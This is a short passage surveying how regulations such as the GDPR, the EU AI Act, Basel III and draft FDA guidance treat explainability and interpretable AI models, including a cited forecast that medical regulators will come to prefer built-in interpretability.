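The GDPR, the EU AI Act and US credit law require explanations or reasons, but they allow lenders to use black boxes. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports that financial regulators go further and expect interpretable risk models under frameworks such as Basel III, a set of international banking standards. But policy documents often use "interpretable" more loosely than Rudin does. For example, a black box with good instructions might satisfy Article 13 of the AI Act. *Transparent AI* also finds that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability.

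According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 with seven steps for evaluating an AI model's credibility. This approach is closer to London's emphasis on testing than to a ban on black-box models.

*Epistemic Compression* predicts that by 2031 medical regulators such as the FDA and its European counterpart will move towards preferring built-in interpretability over post-hoc explanation when an AI makes high-stakes decisions by itself. It also says that its case for simple models would be proved wrong if large pretrained models consistently outperformed simple scores in prospective trials by then.
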